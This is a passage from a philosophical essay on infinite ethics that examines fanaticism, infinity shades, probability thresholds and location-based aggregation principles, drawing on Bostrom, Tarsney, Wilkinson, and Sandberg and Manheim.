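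Infinite value still overrides finite value under class action, but the most likely way to affect infinite value is now through ordinary acts. Saving a drowning child is linked to the saving of infinitely many others, and this link is far stronger than any link to a strange deity or to the physics of the distant future. The ordinary infinite stakes therefore outweigh the exotic ones, and they presumably favour much the same acts as finite stakes would.

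This works only if all the infinite values are of the same order. If some speculative technology could produce a larger order of infinite value, and larger infinities take priority over smaller ones, then the faintest chance of creating that value would outweigh saving infinitely many drowning children. Fanaticism would return in what Bostrom calls "an especially malignant form". He therefore suggests ignoring every possibility that contains higher-order infinite values. This limited version of infinity shades should distort fewer decisions, because people seldom face choices closely tied to such values. But it also means giving up the EDR, and it is hard to reconcile with aggregationism, which gives no reason to ignore a value for being too large.

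### Accepting fanaticism

Tarsney and Wilkinson think that a theory in the spirit of total utilitarianism should give infinite improvements absolute priority. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an infinite future population will exist, in which everyone would have a life worth 1. An act that raises the chance to 51 percent makes the prospect better, no matter what finite number of good lives it sacrifices. Someone who thinks that more good lives are always better, and that a chance of good lives counts in proportion to its probability, has little basis for rejecting this conclusion.

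This priority doesn't settle how to compare one infinite outcome with another. In a second example from Tarsney and Wilkinson, the infinite population has a 10 percent chance of existing whatever we do. One act gives a 5 percent chance of a future where everyone has 2 and a 5 percent chance of a future where everyone has 1. Another act raises the chance of the better future to 5.1 percent and lowers the chance of the worse one to 4.9 percent. The second act is clearly better, but the EDR ranks the two equally at its first step because the chance of infinite good is 10 percent either way. A trivial finite benefit could then lead the rule to favor the first act. Bostrom admits in a note that it is unclear how to extend the rule to different infinite values of the same cardinality.

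Some comparisons have no obvious answer under any rule. Suppose an act makes a future with well-being levels 2, 6, 2, 6, … slightly more likely, and one with levels 3, 4, 3, 4, … slightly less likely. Or suppose it makes an infinite population, half with good lives and half with bad ones, more likely to exist. A fanatic who must put infinite value first still doesn't know what to do in either case. Tarsney and Wilkinson suspect that many choices affecting the far future are like this. If so, the fanatic could again face paralysis in the choices they care about most.

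Ord's hyperreal totals also lead to fanaticism, but he doubts that the solution lies in how we value infinite outcomes, since very large finite values cause similar problems. His best guess is that there are limits on how much morality can demand. For example, it might be better, and praiseworthy, for our generation to give up a large gain so that every future generation gets a small one, but still permissible for us to refuse.

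Bostrom anticipates this kind of answer in note 42. A traditional response to the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much is that someone who does enough good deserves praise even without doing the most possible. Bostrom says this misses the problem, because fanaticism concerns the direction of moral effort, not its amount. Ord's proposal partly escapes the objection, since a permission to choose a suboptimal act could also cover the choice between causes. A person could give to famine relief even if a long shot at infinite value would be better. But the proposal still ranks destroying a million species above leaving them alone. It permits people to refuse to destroy them, while most of us think that destroying them is forbidden.

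In decision theory, *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) offers a similar permission by proposing that people need only avoid options that are stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A tiny chance of an infinite prize doesn't dominate a guaranteed finite one, because the guaranteed option is more likely to yield at least a modest amount. On this view, people can therefore rationally decline the long shot, though in general they can also rationally take it.

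Moral side-constraints could forbid the sacrifice. Bostrom sketches a mixed theory in which unjustified killing, lying, cheating and stealing are impermissible, and the right act is the permissible one that does the most good. This would presumably protect the million species. But it wouldn't stop someone from letting people die to fund a small chance of infinite value, so Bostrom expects the theory would still need a stabilizing assumption unless it had a great many constraints.

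### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a choice of this kind, called Dyson's Wager. A donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds, running on an exotic form of matter, exist in the far future. According to expected value theory, funding the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson argues that we should accept this kind of verdict even if we reject expected value theory.

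His definition of fanaticism is broader than Bostrom's. In his sense, fanaticism is the claim that for any finite value and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite value such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller value for certain. Kowalczyk points out in *Saving Fanaticism* that the word originally applied only to infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) avoid the word for this reason in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, calling the finite view "recklessness" and the infinite one "infinity obsession".

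In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, he has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night. We can call the last ticket better than the first, which is reckless. We can say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Or we can deny that a chain of improvements always leads to something better.

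Wilkinson uses a similar sequence with lives saved, but concedes that a critic may accept timidity. He therefore argues that the anti-fanatical alternatives have worse consequences. For example, the better choice can depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas show how this can happen if value has an upper limit. In a utopia with an apparently excellent history, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, because the world is already close to the limit. If a far-fetched conspiracy theory is true and the past was in fact terrible, the world is further from the limit and even a small benefit counts for more. So under a theory designed to avoid long shots, an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

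The finite view leads to the infinite one. If recklessness is true, then for any finite prize x and any small probability p, there is a finite prize y so large that a probability p of y is better than x for certain. An infinite prize is better than y, so a probability p of the infinite prize is at least as good as the same probability of y, and therefore better than x for certain. With one more principle, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a higher chance of infinite good is always better than a lower chance with any finite good added. The EDR's first step is nearly the same, so its verdict on the million species doesn't depend on any peculiarity of Bostrom's rule. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse recklessness, however. They show that it conflicts with other plausible principles, because it implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes.

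How much the million-species example should count depends on how far we trust our intuitions about tiny probabilities. Wilkinson thinks we should trust them very little. He cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. Kowalczyk is more sympathetic to the intuition, although he defends a form of fanaticism for rescues. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. If that estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so it is unclear whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. The EDR is even more sensitive to such errors, because any difference in the chance of infinite value, however small, decides which act is right.

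## Leaving infinite value out, and the problem of distortion

Under the EDR, the slightest chance of infinite value decides everything. One response is to ignore chances that small, which is often good practical advice because people have limited time and do well to concentrate on what is likely. But as Bostrom points out, it is common sense to ignore an outcome when its probability multiplied by its value is small, not merely when it is improbable. We can ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a scratched car, for example, but not the same chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the value is infinite, the product is never small, so the usual reason for ignoring an improbable outcome doesn't apply.

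Choosing the threshold is also hard. If it is too high, people will ignore nuclear accidents, but a threshold low enough to include those accidents would also include infinite worlds, because a canonically infinite world is more probable than a core melt at any particular reactor. A threshold would help with fanaticism. One set at one in a billion, for example, would exclude the 0.00000000000001% chance for which the EDR would sacrifice a million species. But a threshold wouldn't end the paralysis, which comes from a possibility that cosmologists take seriously.

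Monton defends a threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". A threshold is hard to apply when every outcome is improbable. In a fair draw with a million tickets, each possible result has a one-in-a-million chance, and a person who ignored them all would have nothing left to consider. The threshold therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that this leads to a dilemma, in which one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

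*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim 2021) derives a probability threshold from the limits of evidence. Suppose Robert gives up a guaranteed $1 for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Even evidence favouring a win by 10⁵⁰ to 1 would not convince him that he had won, so he has bet on an outcome he could never believe had happened. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. They generously set the limit of evidence at odds equal to the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, a number with more than 10¹²² digits. This threshold is less arbitrary than most, but it is far too low to exclude infinite worlds.

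### Infinity shades and the Research Council

Infinity shades make the threshold unnecessary. A person who uses them still maximizes expected value, but ignores every possible world that contains infinite value, however probable. Only finite totals remain, so the paralysis ends. There is no fanaticism either, because a chance of infinite good now has no weight.

Bostrom finds the exemption inelegant but sees some merit in it. People formed their moral intuitions in situations where infinite value never came up, so a theory that ignores it could match those intuitions fairly well. The theory would go badly wrong if someone had a direct and reliable way of producing infinite good, but nobody is likely to be in that position, so a lenient reader might excuse the flaw.

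The distortion appears in a much more ordinary case, the Research Council. An official allocating money for basic research must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford Group wants to explore a theory that implies the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge Group wants to study one that implies it is finite. The official believes that funding work on a true theory will do more good than funding work on a false one, and judges the Oxford application slightly stronger on all ordinary grounds. But the official uses infinity shades, and so sets aside the infinite worlds. Because the Oxford Group tends to do best in those worlds, the official funds the Cambridge Group instead.

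Bostrom gives no numbers, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose there is a 52 percent chance that the world is infinite, in which case the Oxford theory is true, and a 48 percent chance that it is finite, in which case the Cambridge theory is true. Funding the true theory produces 10 units of good, and funding the false one produces 1.

| | Fund Oxford | Fund Cambridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
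| Good done if the world is infinite (52%) | 10 | 1 |
| Good done if the world is finite (48%) | 1 | 10 |
| Expected good, counting both cases | 5.68 | 5.32 |
| Expected good with infinity shades | 1 | 10 |

A narrow preference for Oxford has become an overwhelming preference for Cambridge. The official would still fund Cambridge if the chance of an infinite world were 99 percent, even though Oxford would then lead by 9.91 to 1.09 in an ordinary expected-value calculation. It wouldn't help Oxford if its scientists could get 1,000 units of good out of a true theory instead of 10, because all the extra good would be in worlds that the official ignores.

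Infinity shades do no harm when an act does the same good in a finite world as in an infinite one. Pulling a child out of a pond saves one life either way. They cause problems when the good an act does depends on the size of the world, because the person decides as if certain the world is finite. Someone who reasoned like this would bet a charity's whole budget that the universe is finite to win one extra dollar, since they would win the bet in every world they consider.

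This is a problem even under a lenient standard for moral theories, because funding bodies have to choose between cosmology projects, and the official has no special power over infinite value. Bostrom concludes that if funding Cambridge is wrong, infinity shades fail even that standard. A supporter could add a stabilizing assumption that such cases never come up, but Bostrom calls that "implausibly strong".

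A determined aggregationist might answer that funding Cambridge is right. If the world is infinite, neither grant changes its total value, so the choice doesn't matter. If the world is finite, Cambridge does more good. This is the dominance argument behind the EDR, with research grants in place of famine relief and genocide, and the EDR leads to the same choice. If the grants don't affect the probabilities that the rule compares first, the tie-break compares the acts on the assumption that the world is finite, which again gives 10 for Cambridge and 1 for Oxford.

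Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion or list distortion among the EDR's drawbacks, but it follows from the rule's wording. Distortion is also separate from the EDR's fanaticism, because it arises only when considerations of infinite value are tied. The dominance argument assumes that what we do doesn't matter if the world is infinite. The argument seemed harmless when it favoured feeding the starving, but its assumption is hard to believe about a grant that would do ten times as much good in an infinite world as its rival.

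### Counting only what an act changes

The figures of 5.68 and 5.32 measure the good that each grant does and leave out everything else in the world. Bostrom considers a general rule of this kind, which he calls the causal approach. It is a new domain rule, under which people add up only the changes that their acts cause. In his example, a line of people stretches forever in both directions, alternately happy and unhappy:

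…, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, ….

Someone can raise one of the happy people from 1 to 2. The sum of value is undefined either way, but the change is +1, so they should do it.

This is slightly awkward for an aggregative consequentialist, because it means that people ought to do good even when doing so doesn't increase the total value of the world. Bostrom thinks someone might be willing to accept this. His main objection is that the rule doesn't reliably end the paralysis.

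The rule works if people can be sure that their acts have only finite effects, and physics gives some support for this. According to relativity, nobody can influence anything outside their future light cone, the region that a signal from them could reach without travelling faster than light. Cosmology suggests that this region contains a finite number of lives, and within a few billion years we may lose contact with all but a small part of the cosmos. But a reasonable person will give some probability to these theories being wrong. Bostrom argues that if there is a real chance that an act would change infinitely many locations by at least some fixed amount, the value of the changes in that scenario is undefined, which again leaves the whole expected value undefined.

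One could stipulate that only effects inside the future light cone count, even if we can influence things beyond it. But then someone who thought faster-than-light influence quite likely would have to ignore people they could probably help or harm, which Bostrom says is "surely wrong". The stipulation also might not keep the effects finite. If the universe is spatially infinite and goes through endless cycles, for example, an act could affect infinitely many locations without any influence travelling faster than light.

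The causal rule works better when combined with infinity shades. A person who uses both ignores only the possibilities in which they could change an infinite amount of value. An infinite world stays in the calculation as long as the person can affect only a finite part of it, so Oxford gets the grant. Bostrom expects this combination to distort fewer decisions, because the world is more likely to contain infinite value than we are to be able to cause it. Some distortion would remain. Suppose a third group wants to study a theory that, if true, would let our descendants create infinitely many people. The official would have to ignore the worlds in which that research matters most.

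Sandberg and Manheim think the causal rule is enough without the shades. In their view, Bostrom's problem arises only if value that nobody can reach is relevant to our decisions. The value of a decision is the difference it makes, and they argue that this difference is finite in a single universe that obeys physics as we now understand it. The speed of light limits how much matter and space a civilization can reach, and a finite region can hold only finitely many beings and arrangements of matter.

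They concede that it is reasonable to give a very small probability to laws of physics that allow infinities, which is all Bostrom's objection requires. But they reply that expected value may be a poor guide to this possibility. One argument for maximizing expected value is that luck evens out over many similar gambles. A person might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 percent chance of $200, but the gamble becomes more attractive if they expect many such offers, because the risk of losing out overall shrinks. Nobody gets repeated gambles on which laws of physics are true, so this argument gives no reason to let one infinite possibility dominate.

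This is a fair point about one defence of expected value, but it leaves open what to do about the small probability. If we ignore it, we are back to a threshold, though one that is easier to defend. Bostrom's comparison with nuclear accidents has force because an infinite world is quite probable. Once we leave out the value we can't affect, the threshold only has to exclude infinite influence, which is much less likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider ignoring such speculative possibilities, but think this has more serious drawbacks than extending an additive theory to infinite worlds.

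### Comparing prospects one location at a time

Tarsney and Wilkinson offer a way to leave out what we can't affect and still say that a good deed makes the world better. Their first principle, Sum of Differences, subtracts one world's value from the other's at each location and adds up the results. Suppose the two worlds are

0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ….

The differences are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. A location that doesn't exist in one of the worlds counts as 0 there. The principle ranks two worlds only if the differences add up to the same sum in any order. SBI1 already ranks worlds that differ at a single location, so it gives the same ranking for Bostrom's line of people. But the principle removes the awkwardness of the causal rule, because helping one person on the line makes the world better by 1 even though the world has no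 total.

The second principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences, applies to prospects. For each location, and each level of value that it might have, we take the probability of that level under one option and subtract its probability under the other. We then multiply each difference by the level of value and add up the results. If the sum is positive in every order of addition, the first option is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson illustrate this with two options, each with two equally likely outcomes:

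| Option | Probability | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Each later location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Location 1 is certain to have 2 under the first option and has a 50% chance of it under the second, so it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Location 2 contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, and location 3 contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1. Each later location has a 50% chance of 1 under both options, so it contributes nothing. The sum is 1, so the first option is better.

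The choice might still affect the later locations. Suppose a coin toss determines what they get, and heads gives them 1 under the first option while tails gives them 1 under the second. However the coin lands, the choice affects infinitely many locations, so the causal rule would fail. But each of these locations has the same chances under both options, so Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle lets us ignore them all.

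The same reasoning applies to the conscious brains that random fluctuations might produce in the distant future. Sandberg and Manheim also set these brains aside, except when considering acts that might destroy space-time and so prevent the brains from existing.

The second principle also gives a sensible answer in the Research Council. Suppose for simplicity that all the good from the grant goes to one location that would otherwise have 0. If Oxford gets the money, that location has a 52 percent chance of 10 and a 48 percent chance of 1. If Cambridge gets it, the chances are 48 percent and 52 percent. The sum is

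10 × (0.52 − 0.48) + 1 × (0.48 − 0.52) = 0.36,

so Oxford leads by 0.36, which is also the gap between 5.68 and 5.32. The lead is the same if the good goes to any finite number of locations. The official doesn't have to ignore infinite worlds to get this result, because the people whom the grants don't affect have the same prospects either way.

Both principles are modest. Almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds implies the first, and the exceptions that Tarsney and Wilkinson know of all violate the Pareto principle. Philosophers have done less work on risky options. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, found only one existing method, which Bostrom and two other philosophers had proposed separately. It compares options by their expected value at each location. Another possible method first adds up the differences within each outcome, then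 averages over the outcomes.

With infinitely many locations, the two methods can conflict. Suppose everyone has 0, and an act's effects depend on how many coin tosses it takes to get heads. If it takes one toss, person 1 loses 2 and person 2 gains 4. If it takes two, person 2 loses 12 and person 3 gains 16. If it takes three, person 3 loses 40 and person 4 gains 48, and so on. The gain always exceeds the loss, by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Yet each person's expected change is −1. Person 2, for example, has a 1/2 chance of gaining 4 and a 1/4 chance of losing 12, which comes to 2 − 3 = −1. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle gives no verdict here, because the sum depends on the order of addition.

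Some choices with infinite effects are easier, such as the one that left the EDR's first step tied. In that choice, an act shifts 0.1 percentage points of probability from a future where everyone has 1 to a future where everyone has 2. Every location contributes a positive and a negative term, so the order in which the terms are added matters again. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring value from a baseline world where everyone has 1. Each location then contributes 0.001 × (2 − 1) and nothing negative, so the act is better.

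A baseline doesn't always help. Suppose an infinite future population has the same chance of existing whatever we do, but our choice determines who its members will be. Either way, infinitely many of them will have lives worth 1 and infinitely many will have lives worth −1. We can't justify calling the options equally good by a general rule that worlds are equally good if they have the same number of locations at each level of value. That rule conflicts with the weak Pareto principle, as it did for the infinite soccer team.

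The verdict can also depend on what counts as a location. Suppose an act affects how well a future society treats humans compared with animals. If the locations are individuals, each necessarily human or necessarily not, the act improves the prospects of some and worsens those of others. If the locations are regions of spacetime that could contain either, the act might change all their prospects in much the same way, so there would be no trade-off.

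A decision about what to have for breakfast probably has no predictable effect on infinitely many locations, but a research grant might. Suppose the Oxford theory, if true, would help our descendants create new universes with infinitely many inhabitants. The lead of 0.36 would then hardly matter. If all the new lives were certain to be good, the sum would be infinite and Oxford would win no matter how much finite good Cambridge could do. This is the fanaticism problem again. If infinitely many of the lives would be good and infinitely many bad, the sum would be undefined, and the principle would not rank the two applications.
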